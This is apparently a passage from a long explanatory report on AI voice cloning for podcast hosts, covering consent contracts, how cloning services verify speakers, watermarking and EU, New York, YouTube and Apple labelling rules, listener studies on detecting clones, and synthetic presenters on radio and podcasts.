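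Listeners' reactions are worth saving wherever a creator lives. Comments naming the speaker helped Lehmann in Berlin and would help prove recognition in Tokyo or Beijing. Tsuda's case is a reason to act early, and to record the account's name, follower count and any sign of income before complaining, since that evidence may disappear with the videos.

The departing host's contract is the only protection she can use in all six countries. It should require her written consent for any clone, wherever the company makes or publishes it, and name the courts that will hear a dispute. If her network sells her archive to a company in London, these terms will probably protect her better than any British law about voices, provided the network made the buyer accept them too.

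## How do services check whose voice it is, and when must it be labelled?

A contract does little to stop strangers from uploading someone's recording to a cloning service and claiming the voice is theirs. If the service's checks are too lax, anyone with an old podcast episode can make a clone, but checks that are too strict turn away hosts who want to clone themselves. Once the audio is online, platforms and listeners also need to tell whether a person or a machine is speaking.

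### Three kinds of check

The weakest check is a box the customer ticks to declare that they have the right to clone the voice. The service doesn't verify this, and the record of the customer's promise is mainly useful to the company if the promise turns out to be false.

A spoken consent statement, like the one Google uses, is better evidence because the service can compare the voice in it with the uploaded sample. Someone who has only a host's old episodes will probably not find the required wording in them.

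ElevenLabs says it uses a live reading to verify the voice for a professional clone. After uploading the recordings, the customer sees a short text and has ten seconds to read it aloud. Software then compares the reading with the recordings. A customer who fails has four more attempts, after which staff have to verify the voice manually. Because the customer doesn't know the text beforehand, a prepared recording is of little use.

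This comparison is called speaker verification. The software typically makes an embedding from each recording and accepts the customer if the embeddings are similar enough. A pass is good evidence that the person reading sounds like the person in the sample. It doesn't establish the reader's legal name, who owns the recordings or which uses of the clone the speaker has agreed to.

The host who left her network would easily pass a service's voice check using five years of episodes that the network owns, while the network would have trouble passing without her. That gives her some protection, but only if the network uses a service that checks. The network could avoid the check by running cloning software on its own computers.

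### How often a check goes wrong

Speaker verification can fail by accepting someone with a different voice (a false acceptance) or by turning away the real speaker (a false rejection). Unless the service improves its software, it can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

In an invented example, a service sets its threshold so that it wrongly rejects 2% of honest customers and accepts 1% of impostors on each attempt. Of 10,000 honest customers, 200 fail at the first attempt, and of 100 impostors, one gets through. A stricter threshold might cut false acceptances to 0.1% but reject 10% of honest customers, or 1,000 people.

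If the five allowed attempts were independent, an impostor's chance of passing at least once under the first threshold would rise from 1% to about 4.9% (1 − 0.99⁵), and almost no honest customer would fail all five.

Real attempts are not independent, because a host whose laptop recordings sound very different from her studio recordings may fail every time. ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice* advises customers to make the live recording sound similar to the uploaded audio and to avoid background noise. Customers who run out of attempts can try again after 24 hours or ask the support staff to look into it.

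These rates cover impostors who speak in their own voices. Recordings and clones are a separate problem because they may be very good copies of the right voice. In the ZONOS3-Mini tests, clones scored higher than genuine second recordings, so a threshold low enough to accept most of the real speakers would probably have accepted most of the clones too. A service therefore also needs some way to tell whether the speech is live.

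### The Consumer Reports assessment

In March 2025 Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products, published an assessment of six voice cloning products. Its investigators tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio. Four products, from ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, required users only to tick a box or make a similar declaration, according to IT Brew (2025). Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concludes that these four "fail to take basic steps" against unauthorised cloning.

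Of the other two, Descript required a spoken consent statement, and Resemble AI required the customer to record audio in real time. The investigators easily got past Resemble AI's check, and NBC News' *AI can steal your voice, and there's not much you can do* described only Descript's as somewhat effective. By that count, one product in six had a meaningful safeguard, and a clone made with another service could still defeat it. Price was no obstacle either, since four of the products were free and the rest cost $5 and $1.

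Consumer Reports used one person's voice to test which safeguards existed, so its assessment gives no error rates. One voice was enough to show that a checkbox confirming consent doesn't stop someone who is willing to lie. Consumer Reports asked companies to add a technical way to confirm the speaker's consent, and argued that products with minimal safeguards may already break consumer protection law.

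Some of the six services have changed since then. Lovo is bankrupt, and Meta bought the company behind PlayHT in 2025. According to an ElevenLabs guide available in June 2026, customers could make professional clones only of their own voices, after a verification step. The investigators had probably ticked the company's box for an instant clone, which needs much less audio and so is more useful to an impostor. Descript, Resemble AI and Speechify may have tightened their checks, so the 2025 results may not reflect their current requirements. A speaker can check what a service requires by starting to clone her own voice.

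### Marks in the audio

A service can also mark the speech it generates. A watermark is a slight change to the sound that listeners can't hear but a matching detector can find. Provenance data, which is attached to the file, records how the file was made or edited. The best-known standard for it comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Converting the file to another format can remove the record, and heavy editing can damage a watermark, so a missing mark doesn't show that a human was speaking.

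Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to mark certain outputs. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) include realistic speech in a specific person's voice among these outputs. Providers must also make a detector available. Assistive technology that lets people with disabilities communicate in a customised synthetic voice is exempt because it doesn't change what they mean. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the Commission has not identified any single technique that meets the Act's standards, so companies will need to combine several.

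This duty began on 2 August 2026, but services already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to the law firm Reed Smith. That extension, which has now expired, came from amendments to the Act known as the Digital Omnibus. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments were in force by 29 July.

A watermark helps a curious listener much more than it helps the person whose voice was cloned. The Commission says the watermark should record how the audio was made, without processing information about who made it. If a host's authorised clone and a stranger's unauthorised clone of her voice came from the same service, they could carry the same watermark. To show that the stranger's clone was unauthorised, the host would need the service's account records or her own contract.

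### Finding and removing copies on YouTube

*Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) describes a YouTube system that searches for copies of a creator's face. To use it, a creator aged over 18 submits a government identity document and a short selfie video, from which YouTube makes a mathematical template of the face. YouTube then scans each new upload once for matches, but doesn't search older videos. The creator reviews the matches and can request removal, make a copyright complaint or leave the video up.

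Since August 2026 a match can also lead to a likeness claim, which can block the video completely. The uploader can dispute the claim by arguing that the person gave explicit consent, that the video is parody, satire or in the public interest, that nobody altered it or made it with AI, or that the claimed content isn't in it. Labelling the video as AI is not a defence. If the departing host made a claim against a video advert, the network could argue that her old contract was explicit consent.

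In April 2026 YouTube still searched only for faces and told people with complaints about cloned voices to use its privacy complaint process. In September it announced that it would add speaking voices later in the year (Stout, *Made on YouTube 2026*). Macdonald (2026), in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, describes voice as an additional layer to make matches more accurate. If voice only helps to confirm a face match, a fake podcast episode published over a still picture may never appear in the host's queue of matches.

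On 4 December 2026, YouTube began rolling out a tool that looks for AI-generated imitations of a participating artist's singing voice (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). The artist can then leave an imitation online or ask for its removal.

A podcaster who finds a fake of her voice herself can still complain to YouTube. Amjad Hanif, a YouTube vice-president, said in Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025) that the company's privacy process already covered AI fakes of faces and voices. YouTube doesn't promise to remove every reported video, and it considers whether the video is parody or satire. In the EU, hosting services must also process notices about illegal content, whether or not it carries a label. The NO FAKES Act would give American speakers a similar procedure for reporting unauthorised replicas.

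### Europe's labelling rule

Machine-readable marks don't inform ordinary listeners, so Article 50 also requires anyone who uses AI to make a deep fake to tell the audience. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, without an extension. Deep fakes made before that date don't need labels.

The legal definition of a "deep fake" covers generated or altered audio that resembles an existing person and would falsely seem authentic or truthful. It applies even if the speaker consented and there is no malicious intent.

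A host who has a clone of her voice read a script she wrote may be making a deep fake, even though the words and opinions are hers. The European Commission interprets authenticity as including how the content came about, and listeners may wrongly think she recorded the episode herself. Under the Commission's interpretation, she doesn't have to intend to deceive them. Its list of deep fakes includes cloned voices of "a newspaper podcast's regular presenters" discussing the news with a guest.

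She could reasonably argue that her case is different, because that example involves a conversation that never took place and she is only reading aloud. The guidelines also don't bind the courts. But the definition fits her episode well enough that she should treat disclosure as compulsory if she podcasts professionally.

Article 50 exempts AI-generated text that someone reviews and takes editorial responsibility for. The exemption doesn't cover audio, so it doesn't apply to her recording even though she wrote and checked the script.

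An amateur is exempt if the podcast is a purely personal, non-professional activity. The exemption ends when the show brings in money regularly, so an occasional gift from a listener probably doesn't end it, but a monthly sponsor does. When a network runs the clone, the network has to provide the label. A professional outside Europe who posts a deep fake on the globally accessible internet is still covered, because the Commission treats this as foreseeing an audience in the EU.

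Corrections are harder to classify. The Commission excludes insignificant changes, such as noise reduction, and replacing a mispronounced name with the correct one seems equally minor. Changing "the company denied it" to "the company admitted it" alters only one word but clearly needs disclosure. Audiobooks are also hard to classify. Cloned voices for fictional characters are not deep fakes if nobody is misled about the narrators' identity. Crediting the narration only as "read by" the actor may mislead listeners, so the publisher should mention the clone in the credit. Works that are evidently creative or satirical may use a less intrusive label if they contain deep fakes.

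The label must be clear and reach people by the time they first hear the content. A sentence that is hard to find in a website's terms is not enough. If listeners are likely to miss the beginning, the label should appear again later, where possible.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small businesses, the lower amount applies, so a podcast company with a turnover of €200,000 could be fined at most €6,000.

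### New York's rule for adverts

New York takes almost the opposite approach. Since June 2026, anyone who produces an advert there has had to conspicuously disclose any synthetic performer they know it contains. The law defines a synthetic performer as a computer-made figure that gives the impression of a human performer but isn't recognisable as any real one. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

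This law doesn't require the host to disclose her clone. Audio adverts are exempt, and her clone in a video advert would fall outside the definition because it is recognisable as her. New York's publicity statute protects her instead.

A less familiar voice is harder to classify. If a video advert combines an invented face with the cloned voice of a narrator nobody recognises, the figure may well count as a synthetic performer even though a real person supplied the voice.

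### YouTube and Apple Podcasts

YouTube generally requires creators to disclose realistic AI content that makes a real person appear to say something they didn't say, but its *Disclosing use of GenAI content* exempts "cloning one's own voice to create voiceovers or dubs". A host whose clone reads her own script can therefore answer "No" to YouTube's question about AI use. An earlier version of the policy, *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*, had the same exemption and specifically required disclosure for cloning someone else's voice.

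YouTube's upload form, as quoted in MiniMatters' *YouTube AI Content Labeling Update in May 2026*, lists "synthetically generating a person's voice to narrate a video" as an example of what to disclose. Read literally, that includes the host's own voice. But the exemption is the better guide because it addresses her exact situation.

YouTube may label her video anyway. It can automatically add a label to a video that contains C2PA data, and the creator can't remove it. A cloning service that attaches this data to comply with the European marking rule could therefore cause a video to be labelled even though YouTube's own policy exempts it. YouTube says that disclosure doesn't limit a video's audience or its ability to earn money.

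In 2025, Apple Podcasts' content guidelines required creators to disclose prominently, in both the audio and the accompanying information, when AI had generated a material part of a podcast. The guidelines did not exempt a creator's own cloned voice. An episode read entirely by a clone would need a label, but using the clone to correct a name would not. It is unclear whether Apple would consider a 30-second advert material, since it makes up only about 1% of a forty-minute episode.

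The answers for a professional podcaster therefore depend on what the clone does and where the audio appears.

| Use of the host's clone | EU AI Act | YouTube | Apple Podcasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a whole episode from her own script | Disclose | Exempt | Disclose |
| Corrects a mispronounced name | Probably no label needed | Exempt | No label needed |
| Dubs an episode into a language she doesn't speak | Disclose | Exempt | Disclose |
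| Reads an advert the network made after she left | Disclose | Disclose | Unclear |

YouTube's exemption doesn't change European law. The Commission lets creators meet their labelling duty with a platform's own tool, but only if the audience will notice the label. For content that isn't photorealistic, YouTube may put the label only in the expanded description, where someone listening to a podcast over a still picture could easily miss it.

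A spoken notice at the start of the episode is safer. For example, the host might say, "I wrote this, and an AI copy of my voice is reading it." An advert that a hosting company inserts into old episodes needs its own notice, because the original introduction won't mention it. Labelling the advert won't make it lawful if the network has no right to use the host's voice.

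## Can listeners tell, and how do they respond to synthetic hosts?

A label matters most when people can't hear that a voice is synthetic. In tests with short clips, listeners often mistake a good clone for a person, even when they know some voices are fake. Their feelings about synthetic hosts are harder to establish, because surveys, blind tests and real broadcasts give conflicting results.

A listener may wonder whether a voice is human and, separately, whether it belongs to the person named in the credits. To go undetected, an invented presenter only has to sound human, while a clone of a podcast host also has to sound like her.

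### Human or synthetic?

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) describes an experiment in which 300 listeners judged single clips, half real and half cloned. The researchers cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs' instant service, using just two short scripted recordings of each person. Listeners correctly identified 67% of the real clips and 61% of the clones. Guessing would have given 50%, so they could hear some difference, but they had heard examples of both kinds beforehand.

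Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used ElevenLabs to clone 40 people's voices from about four minutes of speech each. Fifty British listeners heard the 40 people and their clones, each reading one sentence, and judged 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones to be human. Another 50 listeners heard the same real voices mixed with 40 invented ones, which ElevenLabs had generated to match a chosen gender, age and accent. They judged 81% of the real voices and only 41% of the invented ones to be human.

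Both experiments used software that is now old. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) tested 138 speech systems, many of them newer, in an online game with 1,768 players. Compared with a similar game in 2021, accuracy on fakes fell only from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. The average for fakes includes many weak systems. Players caught only 61.3% of the clips from commercial services, the kind a podcaster would probably use.

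Psychologists often summarise such results with d′ ("d prime"), which separates the ability to hear a difference from a habit of answering "human". If H is the share of real voices that listeners call human, and F is the share of synthetic voices that they call human, then d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A d′ of 0 means listeners can't tell the voices apart, and a d′ of 1 corresponds to about 69% correct answers from someone who favours neither answer.

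| Test | Real voices called human | Synthetic voices called human | d′ from these shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 67% | 39% | 0.7 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 62% | 58% | 0.1 |
| Lavan and colleagues, invented voices | 81% | 41% | 1.1 |
| Müller and Choong, all systems | 64% | 29% | 0.9 |
| Müller and Choong, commercial systems | 64% | 39% | 0.6 |

The two 2025 results for clones probably differ partly because of the longer samples and partly because of editing. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, clicks and background noise from every recording, real or synthetic. In the other experiment, the only recordings that every listener classified correctly were six real ones, which contained background noise, mouth clicks and the occasional "um". Podcast editors cut many of the same sounds, so a host's clone may be harder to detect on a polished show.

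Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately, though the clips lasted only about five seconds on average. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones. It reached 83% when a speaker read out a question and then answered it. An hour of apparently spontaneous talk should therefore be easier to recognise as synthetic than a 20-second advert, although none of these experiments used anything as long as an episode.

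The participants also knew to listen for fakes, whereas a podcast listener may be driving or washing up and paying less attention. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) puts the accuracy of inattentive listeners near chance and argues that laboratory tests overstate how well people detect fakes. Practice helps only a little. Players of the 2026 game, who were shown the correct answer after every clip, scored 67% in their first five rounds, and those who had played more than 15 rounds scored 71%. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but did not improve their judgments.

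Good clones also make people doubt real speakers. Lavan's listeners were much less likely to call the same real recordings human when the other voices were clones than when the other voices were invented. Müller and Choong attribute their players' errors about real speech to growing scepticism. That is plausible, but some of their real clips came from newer collections than those available in 2021 and may have been harder to judge. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 imitation scam calls to 22 people, most of whom took five of the eight human recordings for AI. Only two people read the human recordings, so one odd performance could explain much of that result. Still, a host who has never used a clone may now have to convince some of her audience that she is the one speaking.

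### Whose voice is it?

Without mentioning AI, Barrington and colleagues played pairs of clips to another 304 listeners and asked whether both came from the same person. The median listener said yes to every pair of real clips from one speaker, 83% of the pairs that combined a real clip with a clone, and 11% of the pairs from two different people with similar voices. So clones that attentive listeners could often identify as synthetic usually passed as the right person when AI wasn't mentioned.

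Tang and Groh (2026) report a lower figure in a newer test, *VIPBench*. They cloned the voices of 100 American public figures with Sonic 3, a commercial system from Cartesia, and collected judgments from 1,290 listeners. Listeners answered "same" 59% of the time when a real recording was paired with a clone of the same speaker, and 69% of the time when it was paired with a second real recording from a different occasion. People sound different from one interview to the next, so the fair baseline for a clone is 69%, and the clones fell about ten percentage points below it.

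Listeners also judged two different people to be the same speaker in 26% of answers, although the pairs shared a gender, age group and broad accent. This is a reason for caution when listeners say a synthetic host sounds like someone they know, as they did about David Greene.

Listeners did not recognise the public figure in 78% of the judgments. A podcast's regular listeners know the host's voice, so they may react differently. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated recordings and clones of their own voice and a friend's, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. People who knew the speaker rated the clones as less trustworthy, attractive and competent than the recordings, or about the same. Strangers tended to rate the clones higher, possibly because the software tends to smooth out accents and speaking styles, which strangers may like but friends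 may hear as wrong.

A clone might therefore please a host's new listeners while putting off her regular ones. The people in this experiment were real friends, though, and someone who has listened to a podcaster for years without meeting her may fall somewhere between a friend and a stranger.

### Three kinds of synthetic host

Detection tests can't show how listeners respond to a presenter, which probably depends on whether they already know the host and whether they have been told the voice is synthetic. The evidence is much better for invented hosts, characters with no public existence outside the programme, than for clones of known hosts. A clone is disclosed if the audience has been told about it, and undisclosed if the audience believes it is hearing the host herself.

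| Situation | Direct evidence | What has to be inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Invented host | Blind tests, surveys and real broadcasts | Whether people stay with such a host for months |
| Disclosed clone of a known host | Surveys about an imagined case and a few launches | The effect on trust and on listening |
| Undisclosed clone of a known host | Tests with short clips, and possibly one advertising campaign | How an audience reacts when it finds out |

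### Responses to the sound alone

Radio Ink's *Study* (2026) describes the largest blind test with broadcast material, which Crowd React Media, a US radio research business, ran with 1,326 weekly radio listeners. One group heard a station promotion and a Mother's Day message from a professional voice actor, Neil Wilson, and the other heard AI versions of the same scripts. In the group that heard Wilson, 59% thought the voice was human, compared with 55% in the AI group. These listeners were about as bad at telling AI voices from human ones as those who heard Lavan's clones.

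Listeners also liked the two voices about equally. The first clip appealed to 60% of those who heard Wilson and 61% of those who heard the AI version. Ratings for credibility, authenticity and likability differed by a few points at most. The only statistically significant difference was that 33% called the human voice funny, against 26% for the AI. This is good evidence about short announcements, where listeners don't expect much personality, but weak evidence about someone who talks for an hour.

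Before mentioning AI, Lavan and colleagues had asked their listeners to rate the voices' trustworthiness from 0 to 100. Invented voices scored 58 and human voices 54, a small but significant difference. Clones scored 59 and the human voices they were compared with scored 57, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in dominance was larger, with invented voices scoring 58 and human voices 40. A synthetic presenter may therefore sound rather commanding, which suits a news bulletin better than a friendly chat.

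Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *A barrier or a booster?* that Mandarin-speaking adults in an experiment identified emotions faster and more accurately in human voices than in AI ones. This difference could weaken comedy and personal stories more than a weather report. In noisy places, however, voice clones are easier to understand than the people they copy, according to research summarised in the Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* (2026).

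The type of programme matters too. *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors*, an experiment with AI-voiced mindfulness exercises, found that people were especially likely to mistake such voices for human when they were unlabelled. Listeners expect a meditation guide to speak in a calm, even way, whereas the same delivery might reveal that a comedian's voice is synthetic.

A network might hope that a host's popularity will carry over to a new character that uses her voice. Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026), in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, tested this with 65 followers of two online creators. Each follower rated one creator from memory, then watched an animated character speak for about 43 seconds in a clone of that creator's voice, and again in a clone of a stranger's. If the creator's qualities carried over with the voice,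 followers should have rated the character more like the creator when it spoke in the creator's cloned voice.

They did so only for extraversion, where the average gap shrank from 1.19 points to 1.02. That result might not hold after correcting for the number of traits tested. There was no significant effect on liking, competence or trust. Many followers recognised the voice but noticed differences from the original, and they complained about the character's stiff face. A better clone without an animated body might have a larger effect, so the experiment provides little evidence about how listeners would respond to a host's clone on her own show. It does suggest that a familiar voice is not enough to make an audience trust a new character.

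### The effect of a label

Crowd React also told listeners whether they had heard a person or an AI. Among those who had heard Wilson, 48% felt more favourable after learning that the voice was human, and 4% felt less favourable. Among those who had heard the AI, 25% felt more favourable and 20% less, while most reported no change. Learning that a voice was human therefore improved opinions more often than learning that it was synthetic lowered them.

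A minority reacted strongly. "It feels like the station is lying to listeners", one wrote. Another accepted AI "for quick little blurbs or commercials" but not as an on-air personality. Listeners learned about the AI only after the test, so the results can't separate dislike of AI from dislike of finding out late. Some of the 20% might have been content if the station had told them first.

Hebbel-Seeger (2026) avoids that problem by varying only the label. In *Voices of Authority?!*, 60 people in two groups heard the same AI-generated educational podcast but were given different information about where it came from. The group that knew it was AI-generated reported significantly less need to check the facts, the opposite of what the surveys suggest. With only 60 participants, the result needs repeating, but it is plausible, since people may believe that software is good at facts and still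 not want it as a host. It is also slightly worrying, because AI-generated podcasts can contain errors.

*30% of Podcast Consumers Have Used AI to Discover Podcasts* (Podnews, 2026) reports a survey of 5,473 US adults by Sounds Profitable, the trade association for podcasting. Of those who had come across AI-generated content, including images and text as well as audio, 35% said the latest example had surprised them. Among people who were surprised, or unsure whether they had expected it, 48% felt annoyed or tricked and 24% were unbothered. These figures are consistent with early disclosure preventing resentment, but they don't prove it, because people who dislike AI may be more likely to remember being surprised.

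None of these studies tested a label on a known host's cloned voice. An undisclosed clone presumably carries the greater risk, because the host's audience could feel misled about a person they trust as well as about the software. No published experiment has measured that risk.

### What people tell pollsters

Edison Research, a US audience research company, has asked the survey question closest to the case of a host cloning their own voice. In early 2026 it asked weekly podcast consumers how they would feel if their favourite host "started using an AI-generated version to host their podcast". According to TALKERS's *Edison* (2026), 66% reacted negatively. About a third each chose "deceived" and "upset", and 28% chose "betrayed". Respondents could evidently choose more than one word.

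Edison's question leaves out whether the host would disclose the clone. Many respondents probably imagined a secret one, since "deceived" would be an odd reaction to a clone that the host had announced. The question also concerns a clone that takes over the whole job, and someone who hates that idea may not mind if software corrects a sponsor's name.

Sounds Profitable found that 22% of US adults considered AI-generated podcast hosts acceptable and 51% considered them unacceptable. Acceptance rose to 29% among people who consume podcasts every month and fell to 11% among those who never have. By comparison, 59% accepted AI for tasks such as translation and copyediting. The phrase "AI-generated podcast hosts" could include clones, though most people probably think of invented characters.

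The Reuters Institute at Oxford University found a similar pattern for news in its 2025 survey of six countries, including the United States, Japan and Britain. While 55% of respondents were comfortable with AI correcting spelling and grammar, 19% were comfortable with artificial presenters or authors. News audiences have particular reasons to want someone accountable for what they hear or read, so the figure may not apply to a gardening show.

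Commercial interests make some numbers hard to compare. The US broadcaster iHeartMedia, which advertises its stations as "Guaranteed Human", cites internal research in which 90% of consumers wanted media created by real people. In the Crowd React survey, 44% felt positive about AI voices in advertising and media, and 26% felt negative. Both results can be true, because a person may prefer human presenters without objecting to a synthetic advert. ADM+S's *New research reveals Australians' concerns about authenticity and trust in Voice AI* (2026) reports a much smaller pilot survey, in which 61 Australians expressed a desire for genuine human connection and concern for creative workers.

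### Synthetic hosts on air

The best-known failure was at OFF Radio Kraków, a public station in Poland. In October 2024, having recently dropped about a dozen journalists, it relaunched with three invented presenters and said openly that they were synthetic. One of them "interviewed" the poet Wisława Szymborska, who had died in 2012. Mateusz Demski, one of the dropped journalists, protested publicly, and more than 15,000 people signed a petition. The station ended the planned three-month experiment after about a week.

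The station's head said its earlier programmes had attracted almost no listeners. If that is even roughly right, most of the people who signed can't have been regular listeners. They were objecting to the loss of jobs and to the use of synthetic presenters on principle, so their anger shows little about how the presenters sounded.

From November 2024, the Sydney music station CADA broadcast a weekday show presented by "Thy" without telling listeners that ElevenLabs' software generated her speech. Her voice was cloned from an employee in the station owner's finance department, but listeners didn't know the employee, so Thy was effectively an invented host rather than a familiar voice. The show reached at least 72,000 people and ran for about five months before the owner confirmed that she was synthetic.

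The journalist Stephanie Coombes publicly questioned whether Thy was real after finding no surname or biography for her. People often discover fakes this way, because checking for missing biographical facts is easier than judging whether a voice sounds synthetic. The ratings don't prove that the audience liked Thy, because people may have tuned in for the hip-hop.

Known hosts have been more open about using clones. In June 2023 Live 95.5, a station in Portland, Oregon, introduced "AI Ashley", a clone of its midday presenter Ashley Elzinga, which handled some segments while she presented others. The station's announcement of the clone drew complaints online. Because Elzinga and the clone shared the show, we can't tell from its ratings which of them people tuned in for.

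For his 2024 podcast *Shell Game*, the American journalist Evan Ratliff connected a clone of his voice to a chatbot and had it phone people, including friends. Unlike the podcast's audience, the friends weren't told about the clone beforehand. Their confusion is good evidence that a clone can pass as real at the start of a call, even with someone who knows the speaker. The calls didn't test the voice alone, because the chatbot also chose the words.

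Entravision, another US broadcaster, has paired the presenter Geraldine "GeeGee" Guzman with an invented AI co-host called Coyotec on its Los Angeles station Jose 97.5. The company credits the pairing with a 75% rise in weekly reach among Hispanic men aged 25 to 54 between March and April 2026. A one-month change in a single demographic group is a poor measure of the co-host's effect, since ratings for small groups fluctuate and a competition or a popular guest can change them.

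Google's NotebookLM generates podcasts for a single listener. *AI-generated podcasts* (2025) describes how the tool's two invented hosts often say "I", sound friendly and often express uncertainty, although the system has no information about the listener beyond the uploaded documents. Students at New York University criticised AI-generated podcasts in an informal class exercise, and Goldstein concludes in *What Happens When College Students Critique AI-Generated Podcasts* that such podcasts work best as short factual explainers. Most of the students also felt that the artwork revealed the shows were AI-generated.

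Mass-produced podcasts can be profitable with very few listeners, so a large number of synthetic shows doesn't mean that many people want them. In 2025 the US company Inception Point AI said that it published about 3,000 episodes a week with invented hosts, for $1 or less each, and could make a profit on an episode with about 20 listeners. Podnews' *An AI slopcaster returns* (2026) reported in November that a familiar producer of such shows had turned to sport, and Podnews' *More fake shows on the way, as Meta's Muse gets into podcasting* (2026) predicted more of them. Spreaker and other large hosting companies have acted against copycats, according to Podnews' *Action on copycat podcasts* (2026).

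The clearest case of an undisclosed clone of a known host is the podcast that an intruder took over from Sanderson Jones. Its earnings don't show that the audience accepted the fake, because podcast apps download new episodes automatically for subscribers, and a download can earn advertising money even if the subscriber never listens.

### Why people listen to voices they say they dislike

People surveyed about AI hosts are reacting to an idea, and they may imagine a worse voice than the real one. In July 2026 Podnews reported on an Edison blind test of synthetic narration from the company Spoken. Before hearing it, 31% said they would be likely to listen to AI narration. Afterward, 65% said so, and 61% had thought the voice was human.

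That is a large change, but the two answers may measure different things. People who have just enjoyed a particular story can say they would listen to more of it without having changed their minds about AI in general. A sample chosen to promote a product is also likely to be better than the average synthetic show.

Much of the stated dislike of synthetic hosts comes from concerns other than sound, such as lost jobs or a company's silence about its methods. Someone with these concerns may still find the voice pleasant and keep listening if nobody tells her it is synthetic. The station's figures would then count her as a satisfied listener, even though she opposes synthetic hosts when surveyed. Audience numbers for undisclosed voices therefore can't show that people consent to them.

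Listeners who disapprove of synthetic presenters may not bother to change stations during a song, just as many people who say they hate adverts sit through them. They are more likely to leave when the host is their main reason for listening and switching takes one tap.

The only result based on what listeners bought comes from Blue Wire's adverts in its hosts' cloned voices. The campaign sold subscriptions to IPVanish, a service that hides a user's internet address. The hosts, their clones and outside announcers each read the same script. According to the companies' press release on Podnews, the clones brought in 26% more new paid subscriptions than the announcers. It also gives a gap of only 9%, apparently between the clones and the hosts.

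The comparison with announcers sets a familiar synthetic voice against an unfamiliar human one, so the clones' advantage may come from familiarity. The hosts' apparent lead over their own clones better indicates what the software loses. Both results come from companies with an interest in selling such adverts, and a large percentage can reflect a small number of subscriptions. It is also unclear whether listeners knew about the clones, so the campaign cannot be classed as either disclosed or undisclosed.

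### What the podcast host could test

If the network kept using the departed host's voice clone without saying so, her regular listeners would be the most likely to notice, because they know her voice and many would learn that she had started another show. Some might blame her for the adverts, so she has good reason to tell them that she has left and no longer approves what the network publishes in her voice.

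On her new show, she can measure how listeners respond to a disclosed clone, because hosting companies can insert different recordings into different downloads of an episode. Half the audience, chosen at random, could hear her read an invitation to join her mailing list, and the other half could hear her clone read the same words after a spoken notice. Each version would give a different web address so she could count the sign-ups separately. Adding a version with an unlabelled clone would be unwise, because it could break European law and would annoy the people she most wants to keep.

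She would need a fairly large audience. The usual formula is n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d², where n is the number of downloads per version, p is the average sign-up rate and d is the difference she wants to detect. The two constants give her an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and limit false alarms to 5%. If 5% of listeners signed up after hearing her and 4% after hearing the clone, she would need about 6,700 downloads of each version.

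A show with 2,000 downloads an episode could reach that total in about seven weeks by repeating the test, but the same people would hear it each time, so later results would add less than the formula assumes. Sign-ups also measure only one kind of response. They would miss a listener who unsubscribes a month later, so the host should also ask her audience directly about her own clone and the job it actually does.

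## Is speech from a clone still the person's own?

Whether cloned speech is a person's own depends on whether it sounds like her, whether she chose the words, and whether she stands behind them. In ordinary conversation the three go together, so people seldom need to separate them. With a clone, listeners may accept the voice as a show's host even if she had nothing to do with what it says.

A presenter who reads a sponsor's script aloud didn't choose the words, but she sees each sentence before she says it and can refuse. By reading it, she adopts it to some extent. A clone can read any script without her seeing or approving it first, so she may first learn of an advert when a listener complains about it.

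| Use of the clone | Does it sound like her? | Did she choose the words? | Does she stand behind them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads her own script | Usually | Yes | Yes, unless she has changed her mind since writing it |
| Reads a client's script under licence | Usually | No | Only if she approved it |
| Improvises answers | Usually | No | At most, she accepted the risk |
| Reads her old letters after her death | Usually | Yes, but for another purpose | Only if she left instructions |
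| Reads a new script after her death | Usually | No | She can't |

Even when the host wrote the script, the audio needs checking because the software chooses the delivery. For example, "I didn't say he lied" is a plain denial when read evenly, but stressing "say" implies that he did lie.

### Hearing your own clone

People are often unsure whether a clone sounds like them. In *VoiceMorph* (2025), Shimizu, Gao and colleagues recorded 21 people and cloned each voice from about ten seconds of speech. The participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much various clips sounded like themselves. Their own recordings averaged 6.74, their clones 4.36 and strangers' voices about 1.5. When the researchers blended a stranger's voice into each clone, the average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 once that voice made up 35% of the mixture.

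The gap between recording and clone is large, but each person apparently heard the unblended clone only once, and the clones were made with a quick commercial tool. Several participants said they could recognize the altered voices by their intonation. The clones also spoke faster, taking 8.4 seconds to read text that the speakers had read in 10.2.

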